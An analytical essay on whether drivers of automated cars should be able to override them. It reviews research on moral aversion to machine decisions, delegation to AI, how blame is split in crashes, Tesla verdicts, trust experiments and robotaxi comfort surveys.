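People might want the driver in control because they dislike machines making life-and-death decisions. Bigman and Gray (2018), in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, tested this with about 240 people in the United States and Canada. Half read that a human driver would make these decisions in a new car model, and half read that a computer program would make them in a new self-driving car. Participants rated how acceptable this was on a scale from 1 to 5, giving the human driver 4.33 and the program 2.80.

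The difference is large, but 2.80 is only slightly below the midpoint, so participants were doubtful about the program rather than firmly against it. They also didn't know which of the two would kill fewer people.

A computer's success rate can strongly affect whether people choose it to make a decision. Bigman and Gray showed this with a dilemma about a risky operation on an injured child. When a doctor and a computer both made successful decisions 75% of the time, only 7% of people chose the computer. When the computer's success rate was 95%, 72% chose it. But when other participants rated only the doctor or only the computer, the higher success rate made no significant difference to their ratings.

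A car's safety record may change people's minds only if they see it beside the record of human drivers. The surveys about overriding the car did not give respondents these figures, so their answers could reflect a general distrust of machines more than a judgement about safety.

Most people did accept a computer as an adviser. Of 100 people, 64 wanted the doctor to decide with the computer's advice, 32 wanted the doctor to decide alone and only four wanted the computer to decide. A driver three seconds from a van has no time for advice, and might not trust it even with more time. Myers and Everett report in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* that people distrust advisers who reason in a utilitarian way, aiming for the best overall result, and expect AI advisers to do this more than human ones. A car that minimises deaths would fit that expectation.

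Bigman and Gray attribute people's aversion to machines making moral decisions partly to a belief that machines can neither fully think nor feel. But their participants were judging other people's decisions, and the researchers acknowledge that the aversion could be weaker or stronger in people with a personal stake in the outcome.

### Handing over a decision of one's own

*Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026) studied people who could delegate a moral decision of their own. Its two experiments had 5,639 participants and concerned charity, not driving. In the main version, a donation in the participant's name would buy a mosquito net for one child by default, but the participant could switch it to vitamin A supplements for seven. The researchers carried out the decisions of about one participant in ten.

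Participants could also delegate the decision without learning the result. Some could delegate to an AI and others to another participant. In the first experiment, mostly with students, 17% delegated when the option was an AI and 6.75% when it was a person. In the second, with larger samples from Germany and the United States, 27.8% delegated to an AI and 18.3% to a person.

This result is compatible with Bigman and Gray's, although the two seem to conflict. Most of Hüholt and Szech's participants made the decision themselves, whichever kind of delegate they could use. Someone can believe that a human should make moral decisions and still prefer delegating to an AI over a stranger when they don't want to decide themselves. The donation experiments therefore don't show that people want machines to make moral decisions.

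Hüholt and Szech think people delegate partly to shift responsibility. They suggest that AI makes this easier because people know little about how well it makes moral decisions, so they can persuade themselves that it will choose well.

People who delegated reported feeling less responsible than people who decided for themselves, and the difference was larger when the delegate was an AI. In the second experiment, 29.7% delegated to the AI when the donation was real, compared with 25.9% when it was hypothetical. Participants who could delegate to an AI also rated its ability to make such decisions slightly higher when the donation was real (2.81 out of 5, compared with 2.63). Those who could delegate only to a person gave AI the same rating in both cases. Since the researchers assigned people to these groups at random, the wish to delegate probably improved some people's opinion of AI slightly.

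People's stated reasons fit less well. In the first experiment, roughly 400 people could delegate to an AI and 400 to a person. The published percentages imply these numbers:

| Reason for delegating | To an AI | To a person |
|---|---|---|
| To hand over responsibility | 13 | 12 |
| The delegate would decide better | 30 | 1 |
| All who delegated | 68 | 27 |

Almost the same number of people in each group said they wanted to hand over responsibility. Much of the extra delegation to AI came from people who said it would decide better. Hüholt and Szech suspect that this reason is partly an excuse, and the changing ratings partly support this. But participants may honestly have expected software to be good at comparing the cost and benefits of two charities. The researchers also predicted that people would delegate more if they had to choose which donation to destroy, but found no significant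 effect. Shifting responsibility is probably part of the explanation, but the experiments don't show it is the main part.

Ju and Kim suggest that drivers have the same motive. When the car was about to hit the pedestrians, 309 students accepted that outcome, and 203 of them left it to the car instead of steering into the pedestrians themselves. One would expect this from people who didn't want to cause the deaths themselves.

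But the students who left the decision to the car were no more likely to hold it responsible for accidents (44%) than those who took over (48%). This is only a rough test, because the question was about a conflict between the driver and the car, not about a driver who does nothing. A bigger problem for the theory is that 239 students, nearly half, would steer into the pedestrians themselves when the car was heading for the cliff. Any wish to avoid responsibility didn't stop them when their own lives were at stake.

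The donation experiments also left out blame from other people. Participants who delegated never learned which children they had helped, and nobody confronted them about it. A driver who lets the car hit someone will usually know the result, and so will the police, the victim's family and perhaps a jury.

### Blame when both the driver and the car fail

Someone who delegates a decision may feel less responsible for it, but other people may still hold them responsible. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) had people read short stories about a car that killed a pedestrian. Most of the cars had a main driver and a backup whose job was to correct the main driver's mistakes. Either could be a person or a machine.

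In the stories where both made a mistake, the main driver kept the car heading towards the pedestrian and the backup failed to swerve. Participants rated how far each was to blame and how far each had caused the death, from 0 to 100. The researchers combined the two ratings and did not separate the car from its manufacturer. One experiment produced these averages for the car or its manufacturer:

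| Main driver | Backup | Blame on the car or manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | None | 75.6 |
| Machine | Person | 59.5 |
| Person | Machine | 48.5 |

The machine made the same mistake in the first two cases, but people blamed it 16 points less when a person could have corrected it. Having a second driver of any kind might explain that, so another experiment compared a human backup with a machine backup. Blame for the car or manufacturer averaged 57.2 with a human backup and 68.0 with a machine backup. The person's presence was therefore the main reason blame fell.

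People aren't lenient toward machines in general. When only the backup made a mistake, by swerving into a pedestrian whom the main driver would have missed, participants mostly blamed the backup, whether it was a person or a machine. This suggests people would blame either the driver or the car for overriding the other when the other was about to avoid the crash.

In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021) found that people blamed an automated car more than a human driver, however difficult the situation was. People therefore seem to blame a machine more than a person when it drives by itself, but they blame it less when a person shares control and also fails.

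Awad and colleagues repeated their main test with a representative sample of 2,000 Americans, who read stories that looked like newspaper articles. These participants also blamed the human more than the machine when both failed, but by only about 2.6 points out of 100. The gap had been about 17 points in the first two experiments and 10.7 in a smaller sample that read newspaper-style stories. The direction of the result is therefore well supported, but the gap may be very small among the general public. The representative sample read only about cars with shared control, so the experiment didn't test whether adding a person reduces the manufacturer's blame by as much as 16 points.

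Awad and colleagues see the same pattern after the Tempe crash, when a county prosecutor cleared Uber of criminal charges and the press turned its attention to the car's distracted operator. The case fits their results, but a single crash in which the driver was looking at her phone can't show that people underestimate the machine's part.

### An override that comes too late

In those stories, the backup could have swerved in time. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* studied drivers who had less chance to act. Its 238 participants read about a partially automated car that had driven well for a long time, then met an unfamiliar situation and prompted the driver to take over immediately. The driver failed to do so, and the car crashed.

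Some participants read about a driver who had been paying attention. Others read about one who had been looking for a podcast or reading the news on the car's screen, or whose mind had wandered to dinner or holiday plans. Participants recognised that distracted drivers were less aware of the road and therefore less able to take over. But they didn't blame drivers less when they thought them less able to prevent the crash. They also didn't shift blame to the car or its manufacturer, which they held much less responsible than the driver.

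Whether the driver had chosen to do something else or had daydreamed made no significant difference to participants' answers. That seems harsh, because supervising a car that rarely needs help makes people's minds wander. Many participants argued that the driver had agreed to supervise the car and failed to do it. The researchers hadn't told them how hard supervising is, and most had rarely or never driven such a car, so better information might change their answers.

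Earlier studies that the paper reviews found that the public puts more of the responsibility on the car or its manufacturer when the driver has no way to override the car. Whether an override exists therefore seems to affect blame more than the driver's chance of using it.

Suppose a driver looks up from a book one second before the car hits the broken-down van. The driver has almost no chance of preventing the crash with a steering wheel, and none without one. Yet having the wheel could shift much of the blame from the manufacturer to the driver. The drivers in the experiment were supposed to be watching the road, so people may be more forgiving in conditional automation, where drivers are allowed to look away.

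If this pattern holds, an override that drivers can rarely use in time may protect the manufacturer's reputation more than anyone on the road. It prevents few crashes, but when the software fails, people can blame the driver for not stepping in. Awad and colleagues worry that the public will then put too little pressure on manufacturers to make cars safer, and that juries will be too lenient with them. They suggest that governments may need to set the safety standards instead.

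It would be fairer to apply Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's test and blame only drivers who had a real chance to react.

Drivers may also respond to how people assign blame. Awad and colleagues suggest that some drivers might not correct a car's mistaken intervention, because people would then blame the machine. That is speculation, but a delay of a second or two in correcting the car would matter.

Expecting blame could also help explain why people ask for an override. If they think others will hold them responsible whatever happens, they may want at least a chance to prevent the crash. None of these experiments tested this explanation. Researchers could tell half of survey respondents that the manufacturer would be held responsible for any crash while the car was driving, tell the other half that the driver would, and then ask who should have the final decision. If far fewer people wanted an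 override when the manufacturer was responsible, clear liability rules might reduce the demand for control.

### What juries have decided

Real juries hear much more than a short story, so their verdicts are a useful check on these experiments. The verdict on George McGee's crash in Florida matches the experiments in one respect. The jury held McGee twice as responsible as Tesla, and Awad and colleagues' participants also tended to blame the driver more when both the driver and the car had failed.

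The jury held Tesla responsible even though McGee had admitted he was wrong to be distracted by his phone (Fortune, 2025). The victims' lawyers said they had offered to settle for $60 million, about a quarter of the $243 million the jury awarded.

The experiments can't capture this difference between blaming and paying, because asking who is responsible doesn't show who people think should pay. Someone who gives the carmaker a third of the blame may still want it to pay most of the money, because it sells the same system to many other drivers and can afford to change it.

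Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) warns that blaming the driver may not work with juries. The Independent's *Judge orders Tesla to pay $243 million over fatal Autopilot crash* quotes Tesla's argument for overturning the verdict, that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers". In February 2026 the trial judge rejected that argument and upheld the verdict. In July the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby group, urged the appeals court to overturn it, and the group's website lists the case as pending. A reversal might be based on a point of law, so it wouldn't necessarily mean that the jurors' view of blame was unusual.

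One verdict is very little evidence, and few others exist because Tesla has settled many of these cases. Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (2026) reports one settlement, over a 2023 crash that led to a defect investigation. *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial* (Lambert, 2026) describes another, over a car that hit a parked fire engine. A company is more likely to settle when it fears a jury's decision, so the cases that reach a verdict may not be typical.

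*Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot* (Stan, 2026) describes a newer case, in which a Tesla crashed into a home in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman. Her family has sued Tesla and the driver. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that investigators found the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which overrode Autopilot. If the case reaches trial, the jury may have to divide the blame between the driver, who says the car was driving, and Tesla, whose design let the pedal override Autopilot.

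## How control affects trust and willingness to use the car

The Florida verdict against Tesla suggests that giving drivers the final decision won't reliably protect a carmaker in court. Carmakers may have a better reason to keep the override if people would refuse to buy or ride in a car they can't overrule. In that case, the override could prevent more crashes than it causes by persuading people to switch to a safer car.

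This argument is easier to judge if we separate how much people say they trust a car, whether they intend to ride in it or buy it, and whether they actually do. Someone might trust a driverless taxi but never need one, or have doubts about it but take it anyway to get out of the rain. A few small experiments have measured reported trust, and they provide little evidence that an override raises it. The evidence on intentions comes mostly from surveys, which can't separate the effect of the override from everything else people like or dislike about the car. The main evidence on actual use is that people already ride in driverless taxis they can't control.

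### An override nobody uses

Oetermann, Dautzenberg and colleagues (2022), in *EMMI*, describe a German project on trust in automated cars. They write that people generally trust an automated system more if they can overrule it, even if they never do. They cite three earlier studies for this claim, but they were setting out plans for future research and didn't test it themselves. If they are right, carmakers could increase trust by offering an override, which couldn't cause a crash if nobody used it.

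*We asked people if they would trust driverless cars* (Rampersad, 2018) describes a survey of 100 workers and students at a business and university precinct in South Australia, before trials of a driverless shuttle there. People were least willing to sit in the driver's seat of a car with no steering wheel or pedals. They liked the idea of letting the car drive on long, quiet roads if they could take control again in busier places. They disliked the thought of losing the controls, but nobody tried a car with controls and one without. The study's main findings were not about control. *Trust in driverless cars* (2018), the academic version, reports that the important influences on adoption were the car's reliability and whether it performed as people expected.

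Another cited study, which put 42 people in a driving simulator at Stanford, shows that what people say about trust may not match what they do. At the end of the drive another car cut in, and the automation would have avoided it without help. Thirty of the 42 took evasive action anyway, including 15 of the 17 who said afterwards that they had expected the car to handle it. The experiment can't show whether an override raises trust, because the researchers varied how capable the car was and what its display showed, while every participant could take over by pressing a button, touching the wheel or using a pedal.

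Oetermann and colleagues cite only one source for the claim about overrides that people never use: Schaefer and Straub's 2016 conference paper *Will passengers trust driverless vehicles?*, which is about removing the steering wheel and pedals. One paper from before the public could ride in driverless taxis is weak evidence for a claim about automated systems in general.

*A Case Study of Trust on Autonomous Driving* (Sheng, Pakdamanian and colleagues, 2019) compared cars with and without an override. Nineteen students each took 16 three-minute drives in a simulator that moved like a real car. Every drive included four hazards, such as a pedestrian crossing the road or a slow cyclist ahead. On half of the drives, the car ignored the wheel, brake and accelerator. On the rest, the students could switch between automated and manual driving at any time. They rated their trust from 1 to 5 during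 the drive using buttons on the steering wheel.

Trust averaged 3.39 when the students could take over and 3.34 when they couldn't. If the override had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 64% of the time. Warnings made a bigger difference, with trust averaging 3.51 when an alarm sounded at every hazard and 3.18 when it never sounded.

The experiment was small and took place in a simulator, where nobody could get hurt. The scoring may also have hidden an effect. The software set trust to zero whenever a student drove manually, so if the averages include those zeros, they understate trust on the drives with an override. The result is a reason to doubt that the effect is large, but a modest effect could easily have gone unnoticed.

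*Law and Order* (Stampf, Knuth and colleagues, 2024), a virtual reality study with 30 people, also found no effect on trust. It compared three cars that reached the limits of what the law allowed while parking. One then gave the user both control and responsibility, one gave only responsibility, and one gave neither. Parking is far from an emergency, so the study provides little evidence about how people would feel after a car ignored their swerve.

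In Mok and colleagues' simulator, having more control seemed to make people rate the car as less safe. No published experiment appears to have compared passengers with and without a stop button on how much they trusted the car or whether they rode in it again.

### Trust in the car or in oneself

People may mean different things by trust. According to Zoellick et al. (2021), theories of trust suggest that trust and control are opposites, since people need to trust only what they can't control. But participants in their focus groups on automated buses thought that more control over the technology would reduce uncertainty and so make them trust it more.

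Both views make sense if by trust the participants meant confidence that the trip would end well. A driver who can take over may feel more confident about the trip without thinking any better of the software. Some of the Tesla drivers whom Suryana and colleagues interviewed kept trusting the system after its braking had made them feel unsafe, partly because they could easily take over. They seem to have trusted themselves at least as much as the car.

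Trust also affects how often people take over, which makes simple correlations between the two hard to interpret. Sheng, Pakdamanian and colleagues (2021), in *Planning for Automated Vehicles with Human Trust*, cite evidence that people who trust a car less take over more often. They also assume in their model that trust may grow when drivers let the car handle a hazard. If that is right, taking over could slow the growth of nervous drivers' trust, because they don't get to see the car handle hazards itself.

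Researchers sometimes infer trust from what drivers do. Hardly anyone intervened in the test-track study with the cardboard box, and *Do you trust me?* concludes that most drivers trusted the system enough not to. That may be true, but some drivers may instead have been too surprised to move, and the researchers didn't use a questionnaire to check.

### An algorithm people can adjust

The best experimental evidence that a little control makes people use an automated system comes from a study of test score predictions, not cars. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked people to predict the percentiles of real American high school students on a maths test, meaning their ranks on a scale up to 100. People could rely on a statistical model, but they knew that its predictions were wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average. They earned more money for more accurate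 predictions.

In the first experiment, 288 people made 20 predictions each in a laboratory. When they had to accept the model's predictions unchanged, only 32% chose to use it. When they could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles, 76% did. When they could replace ten of the 20 predictions with their own, 73% did.

The second experiment, with 816 people online, tested how much freedom people needed:

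| Largest adjustment allowed | Share who chose the model |
|---|---|
| None | 47% |
| 2 percentiles | 68% |
| 5 percentiles | 71% |
| 10 percentiles | 71% |

Almost as many people chose to use the model when they could adjust its predictions by up to two percentiles as when they could adjust them by up to ten, even though two percentiles is small compared with the model's average error of 17.5. Those limited to two percentiles changed the predictions by only 1.33 on average. People who could adjust the model also made more accurate predictions overall, because more of them relied on it instead of their own less accurate guesses.

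A third experiment let people try the model before choosing whether to keep using it. Those who could adjust it were more satisfied with the process, more likely to think the model was better than they were, and more likely to choose a model for the next round. This is roughly the effect that Oetermann and colleagues claim for cars, except that most of these people did adjust the model.

The decision to use the system at all carries over best to cars, because people choosing a car have time to think, as the forecasters did, and can also do the job themselves. The adjustment carries over badly because its risks are so different. Moving a prediction by two percentiles can add at most two percentiles of error, and one bad guess out of 20 does little harm, whereas a slight pull on the wheel at 100 km/h can put the car in front of a motorcycle.

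The experiments therefore support giving drivers limited controls more than they support a full override. A driver might be able to choose the car's speed within the limit, ask for a bigger gap to the lorry in front, or add braking, but not steer the car into someone. If drivers are like the forecasters, that could be enough to persuade many of them to use the car. Researchers would have to test this with cars, because the forecasters had no reason to fear that the model would kill them.

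The size of the effect matters a great deal, because a safety feature helps only the people who use it:

crashes prevented = share of people who use the car × share of their crashes that it prevents

Suppose a car without an override halves its users' crashes, and 32% of people use it. If everyone is otherwise equally likely to crash, the car prevents 16% of all crashes. If an override raised use to 76%, the car could prevent as many crashes overall by preventing only 21% of its users' crashes. Harmful overrides could therefore cancel more than half of the car's safety benefit to its users without increasing the total number of crashes. But if the override raised use only from 50% to 55%, the car would still have to prevent about 45% of its users' crashes, so harmful overrides could cancel only about a tenth of the benefit. Nobody seems to have measured how much an override would actually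 raise use.

### What people say they would use

Surveys often report that people with more "perceived behavioural control" are more willing to use automated vehicles. *From perceived typicality of in-vehicle stylistic cues to autonomous vehicle acceptance* explains that the phrase refers to how easy people think something would be to do. For an automated car, it mainly means people's confidence that they could understand and use the car. The same link appears for automated buses, whose passengers can't drive them, so it provides almost no evidence about whether people want to be able to override the car.

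Nearly everyone in the Michigan surveys wanted a wheel and pedals or some other controls, but that doesn't mean they would refuse a car without them. Other things affect people's intentions too. A mandatory crash setting put off the Americans in Bonnefon and colleagues' surveys. In the Cox poll that Marketplace describes, 64% of people who had never ridden in a robotaxi wanted automated vehicles to be "significantly safer" than a human driver. An override wouldn't meet that demand unless it made the car safer.

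A British poll suggests that people are often reluctant to use driverless cars for reasons other than their own lack of control. In October 2025 YouGov asked 1,000 British adults which taxi they would choose if cost and convenience were equal. Some 85% chose the one with a human driver and 6% chose the driverless one. Passengers can't drive either taxi, so the 85% evidently wanted a person at the wheel, even if it was someone else. They may have wanted someone who could deal with the unexpected, who could also be hurt in a crash, or who could help with luggage.

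### How comfortable people are now

In February 2026 the Pew Research Center asked a nationally representative sample of 5,119 American adults how comfortable they would be riding in a driverless car. Of these, 7% said extremely or very comfortable, 16% said somewhat comfortable, and 71% said not too comfortable or not at all comfortable, including 43% who said not at all.

YouGov asked a similar question in eight countries in November 2026. Adding up the answers that Auto Express' *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars* reproduces gives these totals:

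| Country | Comfortable riding | Uncomfortable riding |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 43% | 44% |
| Poland | 39% | 41% |
| United States | 31% | 63% |
| Spain | 30% | 61% |
| Italy | 28% | 61% |
| France | 26% | 64% |
| Germany | 26% | 65% |
| Britain | 20% | 73% |

People in Singapore were evenly split, and Poles nearly so, although Auto Express treats Singapore as a positive outlier. Singapore looks enthusiastic only next to Britain, which YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* calls the most wary of the eight. British respondents worried most about jobs, which more than 60% expected driverless vehicles to harm. No way of dividing control between the driver and the car would change that.

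The American figure is higher than Pew's, but the two surveys offered different answer choices, so the gap doesn't show that Americans grew more comfortable between February and November. Down To Earth's *Around 47% globally find EVs appealing* reports on a larger survey by the polling company Ipsos, with results consistent with both. Of 23,722 adults in 31 countries, 36% said they would feel safe riding in a self-driving car.

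These figures measure how many people are uneasy, but not whether an override would reassure them. A pollster could test that by describing a car with a stop button to a random half of respondents and the same car without one to the rest.

### Does riding make people comfortable?

In Pew's survey, 40% of people who had already taken a ride in a driverless car chose one of the top two comfort ratings, "extremely" or "very" comfortable. Among people who had never taken one, only 5% did. If riding caused that difference, carmakers could win people over with free rides and would hardly need to offer an override.

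But people who already like the idea are more likely to try it. In a group of 1,000 adults matching Pew's results, about 50 would have ridden in a driverless car, and 20 of them would be very comfortable with it. About 48 of the other 950 would also be very comfortable. So 20 of the 68 very comfortable people (29%) would have taken a ride, compared with 30 of the remaining 932 (3%). If riding never changed anyone's mind, very comfortable people would have to be about nine times as likely as the rest to have tried it. That is quite believable, since someone who finds the idea frightening has little reason to order a driverless taxi.

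Where people live could also explain some of the gap. Robotaxis serve only some cities, and residents who see them every day may get used to them without riding in one.

Asking people whether they changed their minds provides better evidence. According to Marketplace, 83% of the riders in the Cox poll said their opinion of autonomous vehicles had improved after a ride. Many of them probably did change their minds, but they were relying on memory and had chosen to take the ride.

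Schwindt-Drews, Storms and colleagues (2023), in *Acceptance and Trust*, questioned thirty drivers with no experience of conditional automation before and after they used Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot in real traffic on a German motorway. The drivers reported more trust afterwards. This is better evidence that experience builds trust, at least for a while. But all of them could take over the driving, so the study can't show whether they would have gained as much trust in a car without controls.

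A robotaxi company could test this fairly cheaply by giving free rides to a random half of a group of volunteers and surveying all of them a month later. It could also fit a stop button in half of the cars.

### Passengers who cannot drive

Robotaxis show that some people will ride in a car they cannot control. Waymo's taxis have covered hundreds of millions of miles, and some of their passengers must be regular customers. Robotaxis now serve more than a dozen cities, according to Marketplace, and London's transport authority licensed some in August 2026.

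A weaker version of the claim could still be true. Few Americans have ridden in a driverless car, but most can't get one where they live, so this doesn't show that they would refuse. Still, early customers are probably the people who mind least about giving up control, and later ones may be harder to persuade. Waymo's mileage is also an imperfect measure of demand, because it includes trips with nobody on board and depends partly on how many cars the company has put on the road.

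Most robotaxis still have a steering wheel, and some passengers may find it comforting even though they can't use it. Zoox's pods have no steering wheel, and people ride in them too. It would be hard to tell from passengers' choices whether they prefer one kind, because the services also differ in price, waiting time and routes.

Being able to get help from a person may partly make up for not having control. In one trial, passengers who rode alone in a driverless shuttle generally felt safe, and said they would feel safer if they could easily reach someone in a control room. In the South Australian survey, people were more willing to use driverless vehicles with a chaperone on board. Remote help is useless in the last seconds before a crash, but passengers are much more likely to worry about a car that has stopped in a strange place and won't move.

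### Riders and owners

Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues (2023) report in *Adopting AI* that people who used ride-sharing apps were more positive about autonomous vehicles, based on surveys of about 1,000 American adults in 2018 and another 1,000 in 2020. The researchers suggest that these people have already decided to let someone else drive, so they only have to accept a different driver. They argue that people who do a task themselves, such as driving, may be more reluctant to hand it to a machine.

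The explanation is plausible, but the surveys can't confirm it, because people who use ride-sharing apps may like new technology more than other people do.

Owners also have practical reasons to want controls. Unlike a taxi passenger, an owner lives with the car for years, may need to move it onto a ferry or across a field at a wedding, and may still be legally responsible for some of what it does. None of these reasons requires the power to cancel an emergency manoeuvre. A steering wheel that works only at low speed, or after the car has stopped, would meet most of these needs.

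Consumers haven't been able to buy a car without driving controls, so sales can't show what owners want. Robotaxis are good evidence that some riders will do without controls, but we can't infer much about buyers from them. Sales do suggest that the ability to override a car isn't enough to sell it, since Mercedes-Benz and BMW both retreated from conditional automation even though their customers could take the wheel at any moment.

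### Misplaced trust

An override can also reassure people without making them safer. It may lead them to put too much trust in their own ability to take over, since the average driver does so too late to stop for the van. Someone who buys the car because they could "always grab the wheel" would be paying for protection that they mostly won't have in a sudden emergency.

An override that reassures drivers could lead them to look away from the road more often, which would make the override even less useful. There is little direct evidence that this happens. George and colleagues' small simulator study found a link between slow reactions and a strong sense of control, which is consistent with the idea but not enough to confirm it. To test this, researchers would need to compare how much people watch the road in cars with and without an override.

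According to an article from the University of Michigan-Dearborn, people may put the most trust in cars with conditional automation because these still have a steering wheel. Yet manufacturers may skip that level because they doubt that drivers can take over quickly enough. The cars that feel safest to buyers could be more dangerous than cars that don't let them drive.

People can also trust a car too little. Most Americans would be uncomfortable in a driverless car, although Waymo's taxis have had far fewer serious crashes than human drivers on similar streets. Someone who turns down such a taxi and drives home tired has also misplaced their trust. An override that persuaded that person to use a safer car would do some good, even if they could never activate the override in time.

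Not every reassuring control is acceptable. Oetermann and colleagues call overriding an automated car a potential threat to safety, and propose that people in highly automated cars influence the driving indirectly instead. Asking the car to slow down or stay further from a lorry would be one such control, and it would be honest as long as the car complied.

A steering wheel that stops working in an emergency without warning would be different, because buyers would trust it to work then. Carmakers could avoid this misplaced trust by telling buyers, before they pay, which inputs the car will ignore and how little time they would have to use the others. Some people would probably still want the wheel, while others might prefer better brakes.
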